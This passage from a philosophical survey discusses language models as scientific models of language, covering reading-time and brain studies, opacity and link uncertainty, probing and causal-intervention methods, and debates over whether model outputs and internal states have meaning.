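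Children and networks also learn words in a different order. Children start mostly with names for concrete objects and pick up words like "the" much later, while networks produce "the" and commas first because these are the most frequent tokens. Children's ability to learn grammar also declines around puberty, whereas a network that has learned one language learns a second one faster. In 2025 Constantinescu and colleagues produced such a decline in networks, but only by restricting how much the weights could change from partway through training. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman think this resembles biological maturation more than an effect of experience. These differences matter a great deal for explaining how children learn grammar, but little for showing that it can be learned from text.

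### Reading times and brain activity

Psychologists can compare a network with adult speakers by measuring how long people look at each word. According to surprisal theory, a word takes longer to read the less predictable it is. In its simplest form,

reading time = a + b × (−log₂ P(word | context))

where a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the data and P comes from a language model. If a were 200 milliseconds and b were 5, a word with a probability of 1/4 would take 210 milliseconds and one with a probability of 1/1024 would take 250.

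Language models that are better at predicting text also predict human reading times better, but only up to a point. This limit wasn't apparent in 2020, but in 2022 Shain and colleagues found that the smallest version of GPT-2 predicted reading times better than GPT-3 did, although GPT-3 is much better at predicting text. This is likely because GPT-3 was trained on far more text than anyone could read, which makes rare words and names more predictable for it than for people. If so, further improvements in predicting text may make models less like human readers.

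Some sentences are hard for any version of the theory to explain by predictability alone. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most readers take "raced" as the main verb and have to start again when they reach "fell". Huang and colleagues showed in 2024 that surprisal from language models systematically underestimates how much such sentences slow people down. The extra time may come from rebuilding the sentence, which the formula does not include.

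Researchers often choose whichever network best fits the reading times. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) objects that this undermines their claim to be testing only a theory of what readers compute, rather than how they compute it. Choosing a network means choosing a particular procedure, so researchers should find out what that procedure is before treating the network as an account of reading. Resnik's more modest use of a network, only to estimate predictability for someone else's theory, avoids most of this difficulty.

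Brain studies try to compare how people and networks process language. Researchers record people's brain activity while they read or hear sentences, feed the same sentences to a network, and look for a formula that predicts the recordings from the network's vectors. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues found that transformers predicted a substantial part of the activity that any model could be expected to predict. Even transformers with random weights predicted some of it, which casts doubt on the idea that the method detects knowledge of language.

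Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed one of the datasets in 2024 and found that simple properties, such as a sentence's length and a word's position in it, accounted for much of the networks' success in predicting brain activity. For example, if activity in a brain area rises steadily over a sentence, any network whose vectors record word position will predict the rise, whether or not it processes grammar as the brain does.

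Suzuki and Sugawara add that neuroscientists have no agreed map of the stages of language processing to compare with a network's layers. A 2016 survey found that specialists disagreed even on how to define Broca's area, the most famous language region. Futrell and Mahowald point to further successful predictions since then but accept that the evidence is less clear than for vision. For now, predicting brain activity well does not establish the structural correspondence that a how-actually explanation requires.

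### Language models as participants

Some psychologists use language models in place of people in experiments and surveys because the answers come quickly and cost little. In *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, Flórez Sánchez (2025) describes researchers who trust the method as looking for answers that match human patterns and simulated people who stay consistent throughout an interview. Those who distrust it also want evidence that the model reaches its answers by processes like ours. Flórez Sánchez concludes that such simulations are useful for exploration but need support from other methods.

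Both groups face the problem that a network may be more fluent or better behaved than people are. Large models hardly ever make grammatical mistakes, as Millière notes, so a psychologist who studies slips of the tongue would collect very few from them. Developers also train assistants to give answers that raters like, which could easily distort their answers to a survey about prejudice. Researchers can test for such distortions on questions that people have already answered. For a new question, they have to assume that the model's answers will still match people's, or ask some people as well.

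## What can be learned from a model whose workings are obscure?

Morgan and Morrison argued that people learn from models by building and manipulating them. They had in mind cases like Irving Fisher's work with his equation of exchange, in which he knew what every letter stood for. The engineers who build a language model choose its design and training text, but they can't say what most of its billions of weights do. They can still manipulate it by changing the sentences they type in or the numbers inside the network. How much they learn about language this way depends on what they don't know about the model.

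### Opacity

Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person if she doesn't know all the elements of it that matter for what she wants to learn. Boge, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, uses an extended version of this definition. Opacity is different from secrecy. OpenAI keeps GPT-4's weights secret, but a model can be opaque even when its weights are public. Anyone can download the weights and training text of Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, but having them isn't enough to know how a Pythia model produces one verb rather than another.

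Size is only part of the difficulty. Suppose a tiny network has to work out whether a sentence denies that a door is open. Let x₁ be 1 if the sentence begins "It is not the case that", and x₂ be 1 if it goes on "the door is not open". Otherwise they are 0. Two "not"s cancel out, so the output y should be 1 only if there is exactly one. This network gets every case right:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
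y = h₁ − 2h₂

Adding the outer "not" raises y from 0 to 1 if the inner one is absent and lowers it from 1 to 0 if the inner one is present. No single weight gives the effect of the outer "not". Kieval points out that linear formulas don't have this problem, however long. In the formula for reading times, for example, b is the extra time for each bit of surprisal, whatever the values of the other variables.

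Another network gives exactly the same answers:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

The original network counts the "not"s, while this one compares the two positions. A linguist who changes only the sentences can learn which ones each network classifies as denials, but not whether it counts the "not"s or compares the positions.

### The sceptical case

In *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023) doubt that language models explain anything about language. They assess a scientific model by its object (what it represents), its medium (what does the representing), its meaning (the information it gives about the object) and its user.

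The object of study is supposed to be human language, but Leivada and colleagues found that ChatGPT made mistakes no speaker would make. It rejected a sentence about a child having breakfast with dirty socks, apparently because it processed the socks as food. As for the medium, outsiders did not know what text ChatGPT had learned from. In March 2023 its stated knowledge cutoff was 2021, yet it correctly named Elon Musk as head of Twitter, a post he took in 2022. Its information was also unreliable. For example, it listed the World Health Organization among the developers of Ebola vaccines, and they see no threshold below which such errors become harmless. Finally, they argue that users need a research question before they start. An effect that a linguist discovers in a network still needs to be explained.

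The particular mistakes no longer count for much, since later models rarely make them. The complaint about secrecy applies to ChatGPT but not to Pythia. The argument about users is stronger. Leivada and colleagues say language models would be more relevant to linguistic theory if a network predicted that one type of sentence is harder to understand than another, linguists had no independent reason to expect this, and experiments with people confirmed it. They knew of no such case in 2023. But a network could pass this test without anybody understanding how it worked.

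### Link uncertainty

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to learning from a model is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to its target, rather than opacity. We learn the same thing about segregation from Schelling's model whether we move coins on a board or run a program whose code we have never seen. But in 1971 Schelling lacked evidence that real people move house for the reason his model assumes. Researchers found limited evidence of this years later.

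She supports this by comparing three networks that are about equally opaque. One, from 2017, classifies photographs of moles, and its makers reported that it identified skin cancer better than dermatologists did. Doctors already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance can indicate cancer, so the network can help them explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

Another network, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from hospital records, and the link is weaker. It had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its makers suspected that doctors test for diabetes so routinely that the fact that a patient was tested reveals little. The network therefore seems to have relied partly on doctors' decisions as well as on signs of disease.

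The link is weakest for a network that classified people as gay or straight from dating-site photographs. With five photographs per person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones. But people choose their hairstyles and poses, so accurate classification is poor evidence about hormones.

Uses of language models vary in the same way. Linguists know a great deal about agreement in English, so they have good grounds for connecting a network's choice of "are" with a convention of the language. They have much weaker grounds for concluding that children learn agreement the way the network did.

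Sullivan's distinction is less clear-cut than it looks, because one sometimes has to look inside a network to establish its link to the phenomenon. In 2018 Narla and colleagues reported that a skin-cancer network had learned to associate rulers with malignancy, because doctors tend to put a ruler beside a mole that worries them. Evidence about moles does not support a diagnosis based on a ruler. Sullivan accepts that users need a rough idea of what a network relies on, and she would reject one that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), she adds that users need more transparency when mistakes have more serious consequences. By this standard, a clinic that diagnoses language disorders with a network needs to know more about its workings than a linguist who only wants a hypothesis to test.

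### Do the parts have to stand for anything?

*Digging deeper with deep learning?* (Beisbart 2025) states the worry behind much of this debate, which is that scientists who don't understand a model seem to have no understanding to transfer to its target. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge 2024) takes a view close to Duede's, denying that a network's weights represent anything for the researchers who use it.

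Sullivan replies by comparing networks with toy models such as Schelling's, and borrows an example from James Nguyen. A colour negative of Barack Obama looks much less like him than the ordinary print, but it supports the same conclusions if we know how to reverse the colours. Similarly, a network's individual weights need not stand for anything, as long as we can translate some larger fact about the network into a claim about the target. This is a good answer to the demand for resemblance, but researchers still have to find the translation for a network, whereas we already know how to reverse a negative.

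Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats networks as phenomenological models instead. These describe regularities without describing what produces them. Johannes Rydberg's formula of 1888 is a classic case. For the visible light that hydrogen gives off, it says

1/λ = R(1/2² − 1/n²)

where λ is the wavelength, R a constant and n a whole number above 2. With n = 3 it gives 656 nanometres, which is the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. Nobody knew what n stood for until 1913, when Niels Bohr identified it with an orbit of the electron. Physicists therefore used the formula for 25 years without an explanation, and it gave Bohr a precise regularity to explain. But it has only one constant to fit, and a physicist can see the whole pattern at a glance. A language model's predictions may be just as good without anyone being able to state the pattern behind them.

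Boge worries that a network might succeed because it has picked up a real regularity for which people have no concept. He calls this the Actually Smart Hans problem, in contrast to Clever Hans, a horse who appeared to do arithmetic but was reading his questioner's posture. If a language model did this, linguists could have excellent predictions about English without being able to say what made them possible.

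### How far does the comparison with thermometers go?

Chang's history of the thermometer, which Ladyman and Nefdt use to defend language models, also shows how hard it was to find a reliable instrument without a theory of temperature. Suppose we fill tubes with different liquids, mark the level in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, and divide the space between evenly. Course notes from NYU give Chang's figures for what happens in between:

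| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

If there is only one true temperature, at most one of these liquids can give correct readings in between. To find out which, we would need to know how each liquid expands with temperature, but we can't measure that without a thermometer we already trust. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

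Regnault avoided this circle by comparing thermometers of the same type. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made of different glass disagreed, but thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed well. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains, this was not a final proof, since Regnault could always have varied something else. At some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough to proceed. Chang calls the larger process epistemic iteration, in which scientists use an imperfect standard to develop a better one, which then corrects the original.

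Linguists can work in the same way. They start from clear judgements, such as speakers' rejection of "The keys is lost", and keep the networks that reproduce them. They then apply these networks to sentences speakers are unsure about, and go back to the speakers if the results look odd. Regnault's work also suggests a limit. According to the NYU notes, his comparisons stopped at about 340°C, so they did not show that air thermometers were reliable in a potter's kiln. Agreement among networks on everyday sentences is likewise little evidence that they are reliable on sentences with three nested clauses.

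The comparison is weakest on what the instrument responds to. An experimenter can keep a thermometer at a steady temperature and change other things, such as the glass. A sentence's probability, by contrast, depends on truth and word frequency as well as grammar. Linguists can compare sentences that differ only in grammar, so a network can still be a reasonable instrument for a narrow quantity like the preference for one verb form, but it is much harder to say what its overall success with English measures.

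Agreement among networks is also weaker evidence. When Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by the shrinking of clay in the eighteenth century, none of his critics' standards was better established than his. Their standards were persuasive mainly because they agreed with one another despite depending on different physical processes, such as the cooling of hot metal and the expansion of air. Language models with similar designs and training text lack this variety.

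Boge notes that even manufacturers often know only in part how their measuring instruments work, so opacity is not new in science. He thinks networks differ because we may also not know what they have learned from their data. In one case, physicists found this out by training a network to sort data from particle collisions, then removing information about certain particles' masses. The network failed without it, so it must have been relying on the masses. The physicists knew what to remove because they sort such data by mass themselves.

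### How a probe works

Linguists also have ideas about what a network might rely on, such as whether a verb's subject is singular or plural. A researcher can look for this information by training a probe. She collects fragments like "The keys to the cabinet" and labels each subject as singular or plural. She runs the fragments through the network and saves the vector that a chosen layer produces at the last word. She then trains the probe, a small classifier, to predict the labels from the vectors without changing the network, and tests the probe on new fragments.

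Suppose the vectors have only two entries, a₁ and a₂, and both are +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The probe might learn

P(plural) = 1/(1 + e^(−2a₁))

This gives 88% for every plural subject and 12% for every singular one, so the probe is always right. But suppose the later layers set the log odds of "are" against "is" to 3a₂. The probe correctly shows that the layer contains the subject's number, but it reads that number from a₁, which then has no effect on the verb.

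Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this with throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, we might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word for anything.

A powerful probe may also learn the grammar itself instead of detecting what the model represents. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this by giving each word an arbitrary label, such as A for "key" and B for "dog", and training the same probe to predict the labels. If the probe does nearly as well on these as on real grammar, it may have memorised a label for each word.

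The best-known evidence about syntax comes from work of this kind on BERT. In 2020 Manning and colleagues looked for the links linguists draw between words, such as from a verb to its subject. Ladyman and Nefdt report that the best of BERT's attention heads (each of which carries out one set of attention comparisons) found 34.5% of the links, compared with 26.3% for a crude rule that always links neighbouring words. But some heads did much better on one type of link.

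Manning and colleagues also looked for whole sentence trees. In "The dog near the cats barks", "barks" stands right beside "cats" but is closer in the tree to "dog", its subject. Their probe was a matrix B, chosen so that for the vectors hᵢ and hⱼ of any two words,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of steps between the words in the tree

Grindrod cites this result against Dupre, who doubted that a network trained on strings of words could recover hierarchical structure. The result shows that BERT's vectors contain a good deal of information about the trees. But the probe learned B from trees that linguists had already drawn, and its success doesn't show that BERT uses the information to predict words. Probes also don't help with Boge's problem, because nobody can label examples of a regularity they have no concept of.

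### How an intervention works

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it. Millière and Buckner rely on James Woodward's account of causation, on which X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed. In the probe example, changing a₁ from +1 to −1 does not change the verb. The same change to a₂ shifts the odds from about 20 to 1 in favour of "are" to about 20 to 1 in favour of "is".

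Interventions can also distinguish the two networks for "not". If both "not"s are present and we set h₂ to zero, the output of the counting network rises from 0 to 2, while the output of the comparing network stays at 0 because its h₂ was already zero.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager, Michaud and colleagues (2025) applied this method to subject-verb agreement. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers used a second network to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary, plus a remainder. Nobody had to label these features in advance. For pairs of sentences whose subjects differed in number, the researchers estimated how much the choice of verb would change if a feature took its value from the other sentence. The features with the largest effects made up a circuit.

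They then set everything outside the circuit to its average value and calculated how much of the network's preference for the correct verb remained:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole network) − m(nothing))

Here m is the strength of the preference, and "nothing" means that every part has its average value. If m is 4 for the whole network, 3 for the circuit and 0 for nothing, the faithfulness is 75%. In a Pythia model with 70 million weights, about 100 features accounted for most of the preference. In Google's Gemma 2, with about two billion weights, it took about 500. When single units were used instead of features, it took roughly 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma 2 to account for half of the preference.

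For sentences where a clause separates the subject from its verb, Pythia's circuit included features that respond to the subject's number, others that respond to the start of the clause, and others that promote one form of the verb. This is much better evidence that the network uses the subject's number than a probe can give, and it counts against the suspicion that the network just matches the verb to the nearest noun.

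### Explanations of networks are models too

A circuit is itself a simplified model of the network. Its features only approximate the original vectors, and setting the rest of the network to its average is an idealisation, since it is hardly ever average in normal use. Sullivan therefore treats methods for interpreting networks as idealised models and says that their idealisations can fail too.

Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, defines when such a simplified model is correct. The researcher proposes an algorithm with a few variables and matches each variable to a pattern of activity in the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing the activity always affects the output in the same way as changing the matching variable.

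Suppose the proposed algorithm finds the subject's number N and the tense T, then looks up the verb. "Today the key to the cabinets" gives "is", and "Yesterday the keys to the cabinet" gives "were". The researcher runs the network on the "Today" fragment but replaces the activity that is supposed to match N with the activity from the "Yesterday" fragment. In the algorithm, changing N to plural and leaving T alone gives "are". The network's answer depends on what the replaced activity really carries:

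| What the activity carries | Verb after the swap |
|---|---|
| The subject's number | are |
| The subject's number and the tense | were |
| Nothing that affects the verb | is |

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of sentences and report how often the network gives the algorithm's answer.

Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test becomes trivial if the mapping can be as complicated as we like. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, some mapping will then match any network to any algorithm. Roughly, this is because if every sentence produces a slightly different vector, a mapping could identify the sentence from its vector and compute for itself whether the subject is singular or plural. To carry out the swap, it could look up another vector that makes the network answer "are". In their experiment, language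 models with random weights matched an algorithm perfectly on a task the models could not do, which was to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, much as Cao and Yamins do when they compare networks with brains. But a linear mapping can miss information. In the network that counts "not"s, h₁ is 0, 1 or 2, and the sentence is a denial only when h₁ is 1, so no single cut-off on h₁ separates denials from other sentences. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) add that networks may represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complicated ones. A researcher who looks for the clearest patterns could then get a distorted picture of what a network computes. There is no agreed rule for how complicated a mapping may be, so a claim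 to have found an algorithm in a network means little unless the researcher also states the mapping.

Kieval objects that probes and interventions explain the network's activity rather than what scientists built it to study. This is true of each experiment taken alone, but linguists can use the result as a hypothesis about language. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) intervened on networks as they processed questions, relative clauses and other constructions with gaps. They found that the networks handle these constructions in similar ways, as most linguistic theories would predict. But the similarity also depended on how frequent a construction is, on the type of word that fills the gap and on the surrounding context, and they suggest that linguists may have overlooked these factors. Experiments with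 people, the kind of test that Leivada and colleagues asked for, would be needed to show whether these factors also matter to speakers.

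## Does modelling language well amount to representing meaning?

A linguist may learn a great deal about the meanings of English words from a language model, but it doesn't follow that anything in the model means anything. In a 2022 survey of researchers in language processing, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports. Some of the disagreement may come from running together three claims:

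- The modelling claim: scientists can use a language model to represent facts about meaning, such as the fact that everything scarlet is red.
- The content claim: the model's internal states are about something, and can be right or wrong about it, whether or not anyone is studying them.
- The output claim: the sentences the model produces mean something, and do not just look like sentences.

Each of these can be true without the others. In 1949 the economist Bill Phillips built a hydraulic model of the British economy, in which coloured water ran through pipes and tanks. Economists used the flows to represent income, taxes and savings, but the water was about money only to the people who read the gauges. A photocopier produces meaningful sentences when someone copies a letter, although it has no internal states about the letter's subject. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding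 Problem*, use this example to explain why language models are more puzzling, since most of their sentences are new rather than copied from a human author.

A system can also have content without being anyone's scientific model. A rat's brain has "place cells", each most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. Many researchers think the rat uses this arrangement as a map when planning a route. If they are right, rats' brains represented their surroundings before any scientist used a rat to study anything. So even if Veres and Resnik are right that language models are not scientific models of language or its speakers, language models could still have content.

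### From modelling to meaning

It is nevertheless tempting to argue from the modelling claim to the other two:

1. A linguist can use a good language model to represent facts about what English words mean.
2. So the model's internal states represent those facts.
3. A state that represents something has content of its own.
4. So the model's internal states have content of their own.
5. Sentences produced by states with content mean something.
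6. So the model's outputs mean something.

The argument uses "represent" in two senses. Step 2 follows from step 1 only if "represent" means that somebody uses the states to stand for something, but step 3 is true only if it means that the states are about something regardless of who uses them. The same reasoning would show that the water in Phillips's machine has content of its own, because economists can use it to represent savings. Using the second, stronger sense throughout removes the mistake, but step 2 no longer follows from step 1 and needs its own evidence.

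Ruyant argues that a chatbot's "planet" stands for the word rather than for the things it names. So even if a network's states had content about English, they might have none about planets.

The modelling claim can still be evidence for the content claim. If a network predicts usage well because its parts are organised in a certain way, that organisation may be what some theory of content requires. But we can't know which organisation to look for without that theory.

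### Where content could come from

Scientists can decide what their models stand for, just as a diner can let a salt shaker stand for Madagascar. Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, points out that such decisions cannot explain how minds represent. To let the salt shaker stand for Madagascar, the diner must already be thinking of Madagascar. If that thought were about Madagascar only because somebody else had decided so, we would have to explain that person's thought in turn, and so on. So some states must get their content in another way.

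Pesonen proposes that people and animals build mental models by acting in their surroundings, and that a mental model is about the situation in which it helps them act. His subject is the human mind, but the regress applies to any system that is supposed to have content without an interpreter. If a network's states are about something only because a linguist has labelled them, they have the same kind of content as the salt shaker.

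In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad described the difficulty for computers and called it the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each entry leads only to other entries, never to the things the words refer to. Language models work with vectors instead of symbols, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the problem remains, because the vectors too seem to be connected only to one another.

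Whatever gives a representation its content must also make error possible. Suppose a state in an animal's brain were about whatever causes it, and that cows cause it by day and horses at dusk. The state would then be about cows-or-horses, so the animal could never mistake a horse for a cow. Pesonen reports that philosophers widely reject purely causal theories of content for this reason.

### When a simulation is the real thing

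The comparison with Phillips's machine assumes that meaning is like money or water, which a model can represent without containing. Perhaps meaning is more like addition. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, because that would require water. But a computer that simulates a mechanical calculator adding 17 and 25 gets 42 and has really added them, because adding requires only that the results depend on the inputs in the right way.

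If meaning is a pattern of relations or inferences, a model that reproduces the pattern well enough has meaning, for the same reason that the simulated calculator adds. The argument from modelling to meaning would then succeed without the equivocation. A language model would be like the Ising model, which Hughes described as informative about magnets because both belong to the same class.

This reply works only if meaning is nothing more than the pattern, and if the network has the pattern itself rather than a record of its results. A printed table of sums, for example, gives correct answers but doesn't perform addition. Success at predicting text therefore isn't enough to show that a network represents meaning, and theories of meaning disagree about whether meaning is nothing more than the pattern.

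### Communicative intent

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning in a way that excludes the reply. For them it is a relation

M ⊆ E × I

that is, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to convey. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. A listener does so with the help of the expression's conventional meaning, which a second relation, C, pairs with it. When a guest says "It's cold in here", the conventional meaning concerns the temperature, but the intent may be to get someone to close a window.

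Bender and Koller argue that a system cannot learn either relation from text alone, however much text it gets, because text contains only expressions and both relations connect expressions to something outside language. They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable connecting two English speakers stranded on separate islands. It learns to predict one castaway's replies, then cuts the cable and takes her place. It can keep up small talk, but when the other castaway describes a coconut catapult or asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never connected "coconut" or "stick" with anything. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the question about the bear, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

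This has not held up as a prediction about behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that later language models often give plausible answers to such questions. They therefore retell the story with an octopus that nobody ever detects, and ask whether its messages would mean anything even then.

Bender and Koller also limit their argument to training on text alone. It does not cover, for example, comprehension exercises that mark how one passage relates to another. They concede that a program could perhaps learn the meaning of Java code from unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input, if its developers had equipped it to recognise such tests. Post-training also seems to supply more than text, because it uses human judgements of answers, so the argument applies mainly to base models.

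The main objection is that communicative intent is only one kind of meaning. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green distinguishes speaker meaning, what someone is trying to get across, from linguistic meaning, which words have by convention. "Crepuscular" means "active at dawn and dusk" even if the speaker doesn't know that. Bender and Koller say that the octopus's messages make sense only because the castaway can make sense of them. But on Green's distinction, the word "coconut" can keep its usual meaning even if the octopus means nothing by it. Bender and Koller's argument may still show that a system trained only on text does not understand, but that would not by itself show that the system's output is meaningless.

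### Conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus test assumes rather than proves that meaning depends on reference, the connection between a word and a thing. "Justice" has no obvious referent, and nobody has seen an "aphid-sized accordion", but we understand both. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on any physical feature of stamps, since we can imagine stamps that are made of clear glass or exist only online. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that the concept is defined roughly by its connections with other concepts. One pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that somebody will deliver the letter. On this view, called conceptual role theory, the meaning of a concept lies largely in such connections.

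If so, we cannot tell from a network's design or training data whether it has meanings. We have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill illustrate how a pattern of relations could be enough with Church encoding, a technique from logic that represents one system inside another. We can define two functions that each choose between two things, and a third that combines them:

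TRUE(x, y) = x
FALSE(x, y) = y
AND(p, q) = p(q, FALSE)

Then AND(TRUE, FALSE) = TRUE(FALSE, FALSE) = FALSE, while AND(TRUE, TRUE) = TRUE(TRUE, FALSE) = TRUE. The functions are defined only in terms of choosing the first or second item, but they behave as "true", "false" and "and" should. A network might likewise learn states that interact the way human concepts do.

They compare text with a shadow to explain how it could be enough to learn this. Suppose a point moves steadily around a circle and we see only its shadow on a wall, at x(t) = cos t. If we plot the shadow's position against its position a quarter of a turn earlier, we get the points (cos t, sin t), which form the circle again. Mathematicians have proved that this method can often recover the shape of a much more complicated system from a single measured quantity. Text may be such a shadow of the way people use concepts. But the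 recovered circle doesn't show what is moving, which could be a planet or a horse on a carousel.

Church encoding has the same limitation. AND gives TRUE only when both inputs are TRUE. If we read TRUE as "false" and FALSE as "true", the same function gives "false" only when both inputs are "false", which is how "or" behaves. The relations among TRUE, FALSE and AND therefore don't determine whether AND expresses "and" or "or". Adding a function for "not" wouldn't help, because it exchanges the two values on either reading.

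In Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, a planet is exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is not H₂O but another substance, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both draw the same conclusions from "This is water", such as that one can drink it and that it falls as rain. But "water" refers to a different liquid on each planet. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, take this to show that inferences alone don't determine reference.

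Piantadosi and Hill can accept much of this, because they count reference as one optional aspect of a conceptual role. They claim only that language models have part of what people have, and that a model would gain more with other senses, as people's concept of water grew richer when they discovered its composition. Some philosophers go further and hold that inferences fix some of a concept's content and causes fix the rest. Pesonen reports the standard difficulty with this view, which is that one factor is redundant if the two always agree, and the theory needs a rule for which one decides if they disagree.

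Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply a different theory of meaning as inference, due to Robert Brandom, which starts from the norms that govern what speakers may infer rather than from relations among internal states. They argue that language models fit this theory because they generate meaning without representing an external world. On their interpretation, the output claim could be true while the content claim, as a claim about representing the world, is false. But *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that inferentialists also need some connection with the world. Someone who sees a cat may say "This is a cat", and someone who hears this may shut the kitchen door. A system that only takes in and produces text has these links to perception and action only through the people who use it.

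### The history of words

Reference may be much easier to achieve than Bender and Koller suppose. Mandelkern and Linzen ask us to imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who sends the same words in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. Luke has only just read this claim, and it is his only substantial belief about Peano. Although the belief is true of Gödel instead, Luke still refers to Peano when he uses the name.

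Mandelkern and Linzen explain this with the externalist theories of Putnam and Saul Kripke, on which reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head. People once gave Peano his name, others picked it up from them, and Luke is at the end of that chain. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still refer to elms, because she uses the word as experts do. A language model's training text also consists of words with such histories. The objection that language models have access only to form therefore overlooks that a word's history can fix its reference even for a speaker who doesn't know that history.

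Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that language models' words refer. They leave open whether a language model belongs to our speech community, and whether, to refer, it must at least implicitly intend to use words as the community does. They end by imagining Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns English through a screen connected to his brain. Most of us would agree that Izzy can refer to Peano. But Izzy is a person, who presumably has intentions, so his case shows only that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference.

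Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* tries to explain how a language model's words could refer without the model having intentions. On Kripke's account, a speaker who picks up a name has to intend to use it for the same thing as the people she got it from. Koch thinks this intention matters only because it keeps later uses continuous with earlier ones. People are free to start calling their cat Peano, so they need an intention to carry on the old practice. Engineers build language models to use words as the training texts do, and Koch thinks this keeps the reference the same without any intention on the model's part.

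Green doubts that language models use words in "just the same way" as their training texts. People learn "red" partly by looking at red things, and they use words to apologise and warn. Koch does not assume that language models can do these things. Koch's argument also covers only names and words for kinds of thing, not words such as "every", "if" and "must". Green offers a simpler argument based on J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, the act of uttering words as part of a grammatical language. A person who knows which word is the noun and which is the verb can say "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it is Swahili for "The dog barks", and "mbwa" will still refer to dogs. Dust that settles in the shape of that sentence contains no words, because grammar played no part in how it settled. Since language models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that their words have their usual meanings.

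In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch answers that he was comparing what language models do with names, not how they do it. He also argues that a phatic act requires an intention to speak the language in question, so someone whose cough sounds like "go" hasn't said "go". Grammatical competence, he adds, is too general to connect a name with its bearer. If Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and someone happens to have that name, he hasn't referred to that person.

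Koch's last point is convincing. Something must make "mbwa" the Swahili word and not a lookalike, and the obvious candidate is that the speaker got it from Swahili speakers. Green's account of names therefore seems to need a causal history too, although his distinction between kinds of meaning doesn't depend on it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes a third position, arguing against Koch that a language model's names are not connected to human chains of communication, but that the model's outputs can still have meaning and truth-value.

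If reference requires so little, we can't infer much from it about what goes on inside a system. A phone keyboard that suggests "Peano" also got the word from people's writing, and its makers also designed it to continue those people's usage. An externalist can accept that the keyboard's word refers. So the output claim can be true of a language model without giving us any reason to believe the content claim.

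### Function acquired in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the content claim directly. They argue that an internal state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and was selected, by evolution, learning or training, because carrying that information helped the system succeed. Selection makes it possible for a state to be wrong. If evolution kept a state in frogs' brains because it helped them catch flies, the state is wrong when it makes a frog snap at a pellet.

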